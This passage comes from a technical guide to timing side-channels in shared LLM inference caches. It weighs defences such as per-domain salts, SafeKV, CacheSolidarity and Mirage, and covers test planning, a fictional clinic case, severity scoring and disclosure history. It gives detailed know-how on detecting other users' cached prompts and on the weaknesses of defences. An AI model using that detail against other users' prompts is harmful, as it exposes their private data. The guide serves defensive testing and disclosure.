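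Software that identifies the user should set the salt. If users chose their own, anyone who guessed a colleague's salt could share that colleague's cache. The salt also has to reach every layer that stores cached text. Sun and Xiao cite a case in which a shared storage layer left the salt out of its labels, and response times revealed cache hits again.

Separate caches are slower and use more memory than a shared one, because the server computes and stores the same opening once for each domain. Most published figures come from papers that propose an alternative, and these papers tend to use traffic with a lot of repetition between users. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested long conversations, and *Mirage* simulated 64 customers whose prompts all began with the same private text. The table compares times to first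 token.

| Test | Shared cache | Separate caches | The paper's own defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues: Qwen3-235B | Baseline | 50% slower | 12% slower |
| Chu and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1 | Baseline | 118% slower | 34% slower |
| *Mirage*: 8 requests per second | 86 ms | 88 ms | 91 ms |
| *Mirage*: 16 requests per second | 542 ms | 1,858 ms | 611 ms |

The delay from using separate caches depends heavily on load. At 8 requests per second, separate caches added 2 ms. At 16, the server was close to its limit, and the repeated computation more than tripled the wait. Both Chu and colleagues and *CacheSolidarity* found that separate caches were about as fast as a shared one when users' prompts had little in common.

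An operator can estimate the lost capacity with a formula from *Mirage*:

capacity with sharing ÷ capacity without = 1 + *h* × *p* ÷ *w*,

where *h* is the share of requests that would lose a cached opening, *p* is the work needed to recompute that opening, and *w* is the average work per request with sharing. If 40% of requests lose an opening that takes a quarter of the average work, the shared cache can handle 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1.1 times as many requests.

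Operators can avoid much of this slowdown by sharing only a fixed system prompt and separating everything after it. KVGov, the system described in *Governing the KV Cache*, separates customers by adding a different salt to each one's cache labels, and it can start salting where a request departs from a shared template. Chu and colleagues found that, with a system prompt of about 8,000 tokens, this kind of sharing was slightly faster than their own more complicated system. A cache hit on text that every request contains reveals nothing about any one user, but if the template belongs to a single application, a hit reveals that someone has used that application recently.

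### Share only text judged harmless

SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues propose, keeps each new block private to the user who created it until a background check clears it. The check first uses fixed rules to detect patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, which takes about 0.1 ms. A model with one billion parameters then checks for less obvious personal details, in about 120 ms. If its result is uncertain, the main model makes the final classification, taking recent turns of the conversation into account. Fewer than 8% of requests reach this last stage.

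The checks delay sharing but not replies. In tests by Chu and colleagues, SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches. *CacheSolidarity* rebuilt SafeKV from its published description and found smaller gains. The small model took about two seconds per check, partly because it shared a GPU with the main model, and some text probably left the cache before the check cleared it.

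SafeKV leaks a sensitive block only if every stage misses it. The probability is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃,

where each *m* is the share that a stage misses out of the blocks that got past the stages before it. If the rules miss 60% and the small model misses 3% of those, 1.8% of sensitive blocks remain. The main model can't catch all of these, because it sees only the cases where the small model was unsure. A confident mistake goes straight into the shared cache. That matters most for long prompts with a lot of context, where the small model's accuracy fell to about 50%.

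The rebuilt version protected about 97% of prompts in four public datasets. It missed email addresses written out in words and indirect statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly".

As a fallback, SafeKV can make a shared block private again, based on the ratio of different users to hits. Chu and colleagues describe opposite triggers for this. In their design section, the trigger is a rising ratio for a block that few people used before, but in their security analysis it is a persistently low ratio. Anyone implementing SafeKV would have to choose one and test it.

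Even a perfect check leaves a problem, because someone's use of a public text can be private. Sun and Xiao set up a question-answering system that retrieved passages from 48 Wikipedia articles and added them to the prompt. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question could tell which of four candidate passages the system had retrieved first. The attacker was right in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. The passages were public, but knowing which one the system had retrieved showed what the victim had asked about.

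### Cut off suspicious sharing

*CacheSolidarity* records who created each block and ignores the meaning of the text. Suppose Ann's prompt fills four blocks, and Ben's prompt begins with the same two. Ben gets a cache hit, and the system flags the second block. Ann can still reuse all four blocks. If Carla then sends a prompt with the same opening, she can reuse only the first two, and the server computes the rest of her prompt even if it matches Ann's.

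This defence stops an attacker from guessing private details one by one at the end of a known template. It adds only 0.007 ms per request and 32 bytes per block, and the average time to first token stayed within about 10% of a fully shared cache's.

This defence doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess is correct. *CacheSolidarity* estimates that an attacker could guess the secret on the first attempt for 1.5% to 5% of prompts in the four datasets. But an attacker who already has the exact text needs only one attempt to confirm it, and that is the main risk on most services.

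Sun and Xiao tested this case by measuring the attacker's advantage, here the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. With CacheSolidarity always on, they detected the first hit between two customers with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags also leaked, with an advantage of at least 0.97, because a flag left by the victim's request changes how much of a later prompt the server can reuse. They first had to fix a fault in the public code that left old flags on blocks after the server had reused those blocks for other text.

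### Delay cache hits until they look like misses

*Mirage* leaves all text in the shared cache and changes only the timing of replies. It counts the different continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. The reply to the first arrives at normal speed. If the user tries a second soon afterwards, Mirage starts delaying replies to that user's prompts with that opening. It holds each reply until at least the time by which 97% of cache misses would have arrived, plus a 20% margin.

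Mirage delays every piece of the stream by the same amount. If it held back only the first token, the tokens generated in the meantime would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. When several delayed replies are ready together, Mirage releases them in random order, because some servers process requests that match the cache before others.

With Mirage on, three published attacks performed close to chance. On a 14-billion-parameter model, one attack identified the next token for 0.2% of its targets, down from 92.4%. The success rate of an attack based on reply order fell from 68–82% to zero across the three models tested. Classifiers given the timing of the whole stream reached an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.63, while the best ones reached 0.97 or more without Mirage.

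Most users would notice little difference with Mirage. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the first user to send a sensitive text waited 150 ms for a reply, about as long as without the defence. Once Mirage started delaying replies, they took 418 ms.

The default setting has the same weakness as CacheSolidarity, since the first guess gets an undelayed reply. An operator can prevent this by delaying every reply to a sensitive request, but then an ordinary visitor also waits 417 ms. Mirage keeps a separate count for each authenticated user, so someone with ten accounts would apparently get undelayed replies to ten guesses.

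The count also falls with time, and after two quick guesses an attacker has to wait about 138 seconds before another guess goes undelayed. *Mirage* argues that the victim's text will usually have left the cache before an attacker who waits between guesses can finish, but this is a weak safeguard if the provider keeps cached text for hours. In a worst-case test where the text never left the cache and the attacker always waited long enough, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time.

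### A hidden cache hit still speeds up later requests

In November 2026, the month in which *Mirage* also appeared, Sun and Xiao showed that hiding the timing of the cache hit isn't enough. Their argument follows the time that the hit saves:

1. The server processes waiting requests in order of arrival, in steps with a fixed token limit.
2. When a prompt hits the cache on 1,024 tokens, the server has 1,024 fewer tokens to compute.
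3. Everything behind that prompt in the queue moves forward by the same amount of work.
4. The server never pauses while work is waiting, so the queue keeps this lead until it empties.
5. If the provider holds back the reply to the hit, the server has still finished the work early, and the requests behind it still benefit.

This is how the 1,024-token hit described earlier made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 ms sooner. The next table shows why delaying the reply doesn't hide the speedup. For simplicity, it assumes the server handles one request at a time, the test prompt takes 80 ms on a miss and 12 ms on a hit, and each later request takes 20 ms.

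| Reply to | Cache miss | Cache hit | Cache hit with its reply delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test prompt | 80 ms | 12 ms | 80 ms |
| The first later request | 100 ms | 32 ms | 32 ms |
| The 16th later request | 400 ms | 332 ms | 332 ms |

With the delay, the reply to the test prompt arrives exactly when it would after a miss, but both later replies arrive 68 ms early. Each later request saves the full 68 ms, so their combined waiting time falls by 16 × 68 = 1,088 ms, although the server skipped only 68 ms of work.

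When a server processes requests in steps, a small saving in computation can cause a much larger difference in response time, because skipping a few tokens may let a request finish in the current step instead of the next one. In one experiment, a cache hit on 16 tokens made seven of eight later requests finish about 160 ms earlier. An attacker who timed the later requests had an advantage of 0.987, compared with 0.07 for one who timed the reply to the request that hit the cache.

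### How well this works on busier and larger systems

In the replay of production traffic described earlier, a single attempt by Sun and Xiao had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, with the server running at up to half its capacity. Their first version had a lower advantage on 256-token texts (0.50 to 0.94), so they corrected the design and reproduced the improved result with new data.

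In these tests, the attacker recognised 732 of 733 cached texts and wrongly flagged 1 of 782 uncached ones. A positive result is less reliable when few of the candidate secrets are cached. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.61%, so if one candidate in 1,000 were cached, a positive result could be right as little as 14% of the time.

Load had already hidden most of the direct signal. At a quarter to half of capacity, timing the reply to the hit itself gave an advantage of no more than 0.19 for a 1,024-token text. This matters for *CacheSolidarity*, which has an optional feature that turns protection off when the response times of hits and misses overlap too much to tell apart. The feature uses only the response times of the requests that hit or miss, so it could turn protection off while later requests still reveal the hit.

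Results were weaker on several servers, and on some other GPUs.

| Set-up | Text length | At a quarter of capacity | At half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, requests sent to the matching cache | 1,024 tokens | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four servers, requests sent to the matching cache | 1,024 tokens | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four servers used in turn, one attempt | 1,024 tokens | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Four servers used in turn, one attempt on each | 1,024 tokens | 0.41 | 0.34 |
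| Two servers with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, requests sent to the matching cache | 4,096 tokens | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| One H100 GPU | 4,096 tokens | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | 4,096 tokens | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Sending requests to the servers in turn makes a single attack attempt much less likely to succeed, because the request often reaches a server that doesn't hold the text. But honest users lose cache hits for the same reason and in the same proportion.

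Many of the failures occurred because memory pressure had already pushed the victim's text out of the cache. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage on a single server ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. When the cache was about half full, 2 to 11% of the expected hits were misses, compared with 26 to 32% when it was 94% full. With the 70-billion-parameter model at half capacity, the attacker's own requests helped push the text out in 37 to 54% of trials. A provider that guarantees to keep cached text for a set time would remove this obstacle for the attacker.

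Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service, so their study does not show how well the attack would work on one. They tested only whether a known text was in the cache and did not try to recover unknown text.

### Mirage has not faced this test

The near-chance results for Mirage and the high advantage that Sun and Xiao report are compatible, because the two teams measured different things.

| | *Mirage* | Sun and Xiao |
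|---|---|---|
| Timing measured | Replies to the attacker's guesses, including their order | Replies to later requests |
| Attacker's goal | Recover unknown text through many guesses | Confirm a known text in one attempt |
| Server | SGLang, with requests that match the cache moved forward | vLLM and SGLang, with requests in order of arrival |
| Main result | Close to chance once the delays start | Advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 even if the hit's own timing is perfectly hidden |

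Neither paper mentions the other, and neither reports testing whether Mirage hides a cache hit's effect on later requests. The leak probably remains, because Mirage lets the GPU move straight on to other work after a hit, which makes later requests finish early. *Mirage* presents the freed GPU time as a benefit, and it explains the good performance near full capacity.

Moving matching requests forward changes the queue that Sun and Xiao analysed, and Mirage might also delay some of the later requests, so only a test can show how much leaks. Until someone runs one, an operator shouldn't treat Mirage as equivalent to separate caches.

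### Why 20 ms of random delay is too little

KVGov can add a random delay with a standard deviation of 20 ms to every response. In its simulation, where a cache hit took 5 ms and a miss took 50 ms, this delay stopped the attack. Abu Bakar points out that KVGov's developers left field tests with real attackers to future work.

The noise is too small for the later requests because the shift can be larger than the gap in the simulation and because an attacker can average it out. Suppose the attacker compares two groups of *k* replies, only one of which the hit affects. If the delays are independent and the server adds no noise of its own, Sun and Xiao prove that the advantage is at least

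2Φ(*s* ÷ (2√(2σ² ÷ *k*))) − 1,

where *s* is the shift, σ is the standard deviation of the delay and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a shift of 68 ms and a σ of 20 ms, one reply in each group gives an advantage of 0.77, and eight give more than 0.99.

When Sun and Xiao added KVGov's noise to their recorded timings from an idle server, the advantage stayed at about 0.99 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more. It fell to 0.67 for one type of 256-token hit that shifted later requests by only 10 ms. To reduce the advantage to 0.1, they had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, or 9 to 16 times the shift, and most users would rather lose the cache than wait that long. The proof doesn't cover every kind of noise. Delays that move many neighbouring replies by the same amount might work better, but this is still an open question.

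### Why customers can't have the benefit without the leak

Sun and Xiao also prove a limit on any defence that shares text between customers. Suppose that no ordinary customer can detect another account's cached text with an advantage above ε. Now take a customer whose requests run faster because *k* other accounts have sent the same text. If one of those accounts had sent fresh random text instead, what the customer observes would change by at most ε. After *k* such replacements, no other account has sent the text, and the customer's observations have changed by at most *k*ε. The average benefit from the other accounts' text is therefore at most

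*R* × *k* × ε,

where *R* is the full range over which the benefit can vary. If response times can vary by 100 ms, five other accounts hold the text and ε is 0.01, the average saving is at most 5 ms. With no leakage at all, the saving is zero. The limit is much looser when response times vary widely. With a range of ten seconds, the same leakage would allow an average saving of up to 500 ms, which is more than many cache hits save.

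The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Customers stay within the provider's rate limits. Nobody has shown whether a provider could safely reserve the benefit for customers above them.
- The limit on leakage holds for all traffic patterns, including an idle server.
- The other accounts don't reveal the text through their own behaviour, for example by changing their later requests according to what a reply says.
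- The time a step takes depends on the amount of work and not on the content of the text. This excludes mixture-of-experts models, although the attack itself still worked on one.

A provider can avoid the leak and still skip the computation by delaying replies so that customers get no speedup from sharing the cache. The server would calculate the schedule it would have followed if every hit between customers had been a miss, and release each reply at its time in that schedule. The provider would still save some energy while the GPU sits idle.

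Padding can use up the time that caching saves because the provider doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. It has to allow for the longest plausible time in every step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. In the paper's measurements, a full step took about 156 ms, with an uncertainty of at least 0.13%, or 0.2 ms. At 0.2 ms per step, padding on a busy server would use up the 68 ms saved by one hit on 1,024 tokens in about 340 steps, or less than a minute. With a cruder prediction, uncertain by 16%, it would do so in less than half a second.

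The method also needs exact timers and a model whose output for one request doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch, which the tested version of vLLM doesn't provide. The proof covers only a single server. In a small experiment with real GPU calculations, steps ran faster after the idle time left by a cache hit, and the difference leaked when the safety margin was too small.

Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each trust domain. A provider that still wants to share text across domains should make this an explicit option and state that it leaks information.

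### Acceptance checks

**Each trust domain needs its own cache salt.** A trust domain is a group whose prompts other groups shouldn't learn about, and it may be a team or a single user within one customer account. To test the separation, an operator can plant a text from one group and check that no other group can get a cache hit on it, while the first group still can. The operator can repeat this on every server and storage layer, and also try to submit another group's salt from an ordinary account.

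**Resellers need to pass customer boundaries on to the provider.** A provider can't separate a reseller's customers if all their requests arrive under one shared credential. Testers should run the same test with two of the reseller's end users, on each route and fallback, and confirm that every gateway preserves the salt.

**Later requests reveal nothing either.** On a test server, the tester compares a cached and an uncached planted text, timing both the reply to each text and unrelated requests waiting behind it. The tester repeats the comparison with the server idle and at normal load, and also checks the token counts and bills. With about 190 trials in each condition, the margin of error on an advantage near zero is roughly 0.1. If the defence only delays replies, the tester can apply the delays to timings already recorded without the defence instead of running the model again.

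**The effect on performance has been measured.** The operator can replay the service's own traffic with a shared cache and with separate ones, and compare the median and slowest response times, throughput and memory use. The test should include a run near full capacity, because separate caches may seem to make almost no difference on a quiet server. If the service still performs acceptably with separate caches at the busiest time of day, the operator has little reason to choose a more complicated defence that leaks information.

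## Plan the tests, rate the findings and report them

Few teams have time to run every test described so far. Which ones to run depends mostly on who shares the system and who can run code on it.

| Deployment | Test first | Usually skip |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | Cache sharing between unrelated customers, and topic detection from streamed answers | Programs on the same machine |
| Application behind a reseller | Cache sharing between two of the reseller's customers, on every route | Model size and local hardware |
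| Company's shared server | Logs and cache settings, then cache sharing between groups of staff | Model size |
| Personal device | Prompt logs, file permissions and open network ports | Cache sharing between customers |

For a hosted chatbot, the network observer was the top threat in the earlier ranking, but testing for it takes at least two weeks of traffic, so it makes sense to start recording at once and run the cache test in the meantime. An outside tester can skip the hardware tests because customers can't normally run programs on the provider's servers, but the provider needs to run them if it rents out other GPUs in the same machines.

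The owner of an application that uses a model through a reseller should open a second account with that reseller and run the four-request sequence across both accounts. If one account gets cache hits on the other's prompts, the owner can repeat the test with their own provider credentials to see whether the shared credential is the likely cause. If there are no such hits on any route, testing the provider directly adds little. The owner can also ignore leaks about the model's size, which is the provider's secret.

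A company can check its own server's settings for a missing cache salt or a readable prompt log. Finding either one shows that prompts could leak, and it's faster than timing a thousand requests. The network test is worth running if staff reach the server over Wi-Fi or from home.

On a personal device, timing tests are pointless if the owner is the only user and runs no untrusted software. The owner should still check whether the app accepts connections from other machines. If it does, the device needs the same tests as a small shared server.

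Tests that the plan leaves out should appear in the report as untested, not as passed.

### Rules of conduct

Testers need written permission that names the systems, accounts, dates, maximum request rate and a person who can stop the test. An application's owner can't give permission on behalf of the model provider, so testers must also check the provider's terms for security research.

The tester should own every account used in the test, including the victim's. Planting random text protects other customers' privacy and keeps the result accurate, because a probe made of random letters can't match anything a real person sent. An invented medical letter could match a real one if both open the same way, so realistic secrets should start with a random code. If someone else's data still turns up, the tester should stop, keep no copy and tell the operator.

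The tester should send requests slowly enough not to disturb other users. *CacheProbe* left 500 ms between requests. For network tests, Carlini and Nasr kept only the packets to and from the model server's address, discarded the encrypted contents and recorded the arrival times. Most tests need only packet arrival times, sizes and directions. The tester should encrypt these recordings and set a date for deleting them.

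### Worked example: a clinic with a slow server and a hosted fallback

This clinic is fictional, and every number about it is invented, including the test results.

Its 40 staff use an open model to summarise patients' notes. The model runs on a local server that has no GPU and processes 200 prompt tokens per second. When more than three requests are waiting, a router sends new ones to a hosted model through a reseller, which can use either of two routes. Clinicians may read every note, but reception staff may not, so the two groups are separate trust domains.

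The tester creates account A for a clinician, B for a receptionist and C for an unrelated customer of the reseller.

| Plan (all values invented) | Local server | Hosted fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted secret | A 600-token invented note that starts with a random code | A text of 5,000 random letters |
| Accounts | A plants, B probes | A plants, and either B or C probes |
| Signal | Time to first token | Number of cached tokens |
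| Load | Quiet evenings, ordinary workdays, and evenings with two background programs | Ordinary workdays |
| Sample budget | 400 pairs of timings at each load | 61 valid trials for each pair of accounts on each route |
| Stopping rule | After 400 pairs | After 61 valid trials, three hits or 90 attempts |

All prompts on the local server begin with the same 400-token template, so the template hits the cache in both conditions, and they differ only in whether the note does too. A hit on the note saves 600 ÷ 200 = 3 seconds. Savings on this scale are plausible for local models. In *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, obormot reports that cache misses took 17.8 times as long as hits on a llama.cpp server.

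The router chooses each request's destination by queue length, so it could switch from the slow local destination to the fast hosted one halfway through the test. The tester therefore fixes the destination for each run.

The clinic wants to detect any local leak with Cohen's *d* of at least 0.3. Correcting for three load conditions lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 1.67%, and the earlier formula then gives about 300 timings per group for 90% power. The clinic plans 400 because such estimates are often too low, and spreads them over eight days. Each pair takes four requests:

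1. A sends a planted note.
2. B sends the same note.
3. A sends an unrelated note.
4. B sends a new note.

Every request except the second makes the server process 600 new tokens. This takes nine seconds per pair, so 400 pairs take an hour on an idle server. The positive control is a further set of requests in which A repeats its own notes, and the negative control compares two uncached groups.

On the hosted fallback, testing two pairs of accounts on each of two routes, with 61 trials per combination and four requests per trial, takes 976 requests and 4.88 million prompt tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that costs $4.88.

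Nobody analyses the local timings before the last run. The hosted test may stop at three hits if unrelated texts show no cached tokens. The tester also stops any run in which a staff member waits more than 20 seconds for a reply, and uses the background programs only in the evening so that they don't delay anyone's care.

The clinic agrees on the first two columns of the next table before the test begins.

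| If the test finds that | The clinic will | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| A can't detect hits on its own text | Repair the test and start again | A's hits were clear on the server and both routes |
| B can detect A's notes on the local server at any load | Give each group its own cache and retest | *d* = 4 on quiet evenings, 0.5 with background programs |
| B can detect A's texts on the hosted fallback | Use a separate provider account for each group | Three hits in three trials on both routes |
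| C can detect A's texts on the hosted fallback | Stop sending notes by that route until it has its own provider account | Route 1: no hits in 61 trials. Route 2: three hits in 45 |
| No other account gets a hit, with enough valid trials | Accept the route and state the limit of the test | Route 1 passes for account C only |

Even on route 1, up to about 5% of C's requests might hit A's text, because 61 trials without a hit can't rule out a rate that low.

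The clinic postpones the network test to a second round and reports that it hasn't been done. Until then, it turns off streaming on the hosted fallback, which hides the timing between parts of each summary from the internet provider, but not the summary's length or the total time it takes.

### Rate the findings

The earlier ranking helped decide what to test. With the results, the tester can replace guesses about each leak with measurements. The scale below gives one to three points on each of five criteria. The cut-offs are judgements, and an organisation may want to change them.

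| Criterion | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Code on the same machine, or control of the application | A position on the network, or a login inside the organisation | An ordinary public account |
| Information gained | Activity levels or the model's design | Business information | Facts about someone's health, legal position or private life |
| Reliability under realistic load | Finds under 10% of real cases | Finds 10 to 80% | Finds over 80% |
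| Requests required | More than 1,000 | 10 to 1,000 | Fewer than 10, or none |
| People affected | Dozens | Thousands | Millions |

The reliability row assumes a threshold that wrongly flags no more than 1% of other cases. Realistic load includes quiet periods, because an attacker can wait for one. A total of 5 to 8 is rated low, 9 to 11 moderate and 12 to 15 high. A finding that scores 1 for reliability is rated moderate at most, whatever its total.

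On the clinic's local server, a receptionist could check for a note with one request. If response times follow a bell curve, that request would detect about 95% of cached notes at the 1% threshold when the server is quiet (*d* = 4), but only 3% when background programs are running (*d* = 0.5). The rating uses the quiet result. With 9,000 patients (also an invented figure), the leak scores 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 13, which is high.

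The leak to outside customers on route 2 scores 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 12, but the limit caps its rating at moderate because only 3 of 45 probes succeeded. The clinic should still close the route, because a hit there is rare but almost conclusive.

A single rating for all timing leaks would hide this difference. The *Side Channel Leakage* entry in AATMF, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, rates the whole family "medium".

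### When to test again

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends reassessing at least once a year and after significant changes (*AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers*). For timing leaks, at least seven kinds of change are significant.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Engine version | Default settings or cache labels may differ | Cache sharing between accounts |
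| Scheduler | A cache hit may affect the order of replies or the requests behind it | Reply order and later requests |
| Cache policy | More people may share a cache, or text may stay in it longer | Cache sharing, including after longer delays |
| Draft model | Different text becomes predictable, which changes the rhythm | Topic detection with retrained classifiers |
| Accelerator or its firmware | The time saved changes, and new shared parts may leak | Cache timing at each load, and local tests |
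| Router | Requests may reach other servers or models | Every route and fallback |
| Reseller | Different credentials may reach the provider | Cache sharing, using a new second account |

Some updates speed up some text more than other text. Carlini and Nasr list eight methods whose speed depends on the content, including speculative decoding and "mixture of depths", in which the model skips some layers for some tokens. They confirmed the timing leak in five with public code and inferred it for the other three from the algorithm. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, speeds up every prompt and doesn't create this kind of leak. It can still change how much time a cache hit saves, so the cache test needs repeating.

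An engine update can also matter for reasons unrelated to the model. GCVE's *CWE-385 Covert Timing Channel*, a list of known timing flaws, includes an October 2025 advisory about how vLLM checked API keys. How long the check took could have helped an attacker find a valid key faster than by trying every possibility.

Hosted services often change without notice, so their customers need a small regular check, such as ten four-request sequences a week. They can also run an old topic classifier on new traffic. If its accuracy suddenly drops, the service has probably changed, and the tester should retrain the classifier before concluding that the leak is gone.

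### What happened when researchers reported leaks

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues reported their findings to every provider where they had detected caching. They gave the providers 60 days before publication, and ended up waiting longer. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

Carlini and Nasr informed OpenAI in January 2024 and Anthropic in April, and published in October. Their disclosure statement gives no deadline and doesn't mention any response.

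OpenRouter was contacted about *CacheProbe* on 14 November 2025, two days after the experiments began, and was sent a draft of the paper on 12 December. It acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, which was still private, but did not reply after being sent an invitation. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues still found customers sharing caches on some OpenRouter routes.

The better outcome may be due as much to an easier fix as to the 60-day deadline. A provider can restrict its own cache fairly easily. Hiding the timing of a stream uses more bandwidth or slows the stream, and a large gateway may not be able to get enough separate accounts from the provider. *CacheProbe* also describes a gap in responsibility, in which neither the provider nor the gateway may notice the leak unless someone tests for it. Anyone who finds such a leak should therefore notify both companies.

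The first fix may also be partial. McDonald and Bar Or describe the changes providers made after their disclosure as initial countermeasures. It seems reasonable to set a deadline and extend it for providers that are still working on a fix.

### What security guidance asks for

The clearest official mention of timing comes from OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. It released a new edition of its ten main risks for language model applications on 3 August 2026. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide, the entry on sensitive information disclosure now covers timing, token length and cache-hit behaviour, and developers should apply the same classification and redaction rules to these as to the model's answer. Versa Networks' *The New OWASP GenAI Top 10 and Why Network Security Matters* also lists timing and token length among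 the additions. The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, doesn't mention timing.

The new wording gives testers a recognised category for their findings. It is less helpful for fixing them, because redaction does not work on delays. The list also leaves test methods to other OWASP guides, so testers have to choose their own sample sizes and pass marks.

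OWASP's guide to data security for generative AI seems more specific about the fix. *AI Data Protection in 2026*, an account of the guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, lists dividing the KV cache between customers as one of the controls to prevent leaks. NVIDIA gives similar advice for shared servers and suggests watching for customers who try many variations of a prompt. This monitoring would miss someone who confirms a known text with one request.

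OWASP also publishes the AI Security Verification Standard, whose first version has 191 testable requirements. Its *Appendix A Glossary* lists timing in shared AI infrastructure as a possible covert channel (an unintended path for information). A pre-release copy of one chapter, *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, has requirements for rate limits and for detecting attempts to copy a model, but none about timing. It also includes testing defences against attacks designed to defeat them, which testers can apply to a padded or delayed stream. The standard's 11 other chapters, including one on infrastructure, may still cover timing.

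MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains catalogues of attacks and weaknesses, has a less clear position. Its *TID-330* describes timing leaks in cryptographic code on embedded devices, not in AI models. AATMF links timing leaks in language models to technique AML.T0024 in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, but that classification is AATMF's, not MITRE's. AATMF also rates fixed response times as highly effective, the same rating it gives separate caches. Sun and Xiao's results contradict this, because a cache hit still speeds up later requests even when its own reply is delayed.

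The link to NIST, the US standards institute, is weaker still. OWASP describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a guide to governance and says that OWASP's own standard supplies the technical tests. OWASP also says that the 2026 list maps to NIST and ATLAS, but that doesn't show that either one mentions timing leaks or requires a test for them. A report that claims compliance should quote the exact clause.

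### What the report must contain

Another team needs the following to repeat the test:

- The model, engine version, settings, hardware and firmware. For a hosted service, the provider, region and service tier.
- How the accounts relate to each other, and whose credentials reached the provider on each route.
- The planted texts, or the program and random seed that produced them, with token counts.
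- The dates, times of day, order of requests, pauses between them and load.
- Where the clock started and stopped, and how the analysis handled retries, timeouts and failures.
- The sample size, significance threshold and stopping rule, with any departures from the plan.
- All results, including controls and inconclusive runs, with effect sizes and separate rates for missed leaks and false alarms.
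- The raw timings and the analysis code, without credentials or network addresses.
- The score on each severity criterion, and the tests left out.
- The testers' ties to any company involved. Gu and colleagues, for example, disclosed that one of them had co-founded Together AI, a provider in their audit.

Request counts should include the requests that prepare the cache. *CacheProbe* reports about 9,000 requests, which matches two timed requests for each of 250 pairs in 18 experiments. Its procedure also sends one request per pair to fill the cache, which would bring the total to 13,500. A budget based on the published figure would then cover only two-thirds of the requests.

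References to security guidance need to include the edition, because category numbers can change between editions. AATMF lists timing leaks under OWASP's "LLM06" without giving a year. LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure in the 2023 list, excessive agency in 2025, and unbounded consumption in 2026.
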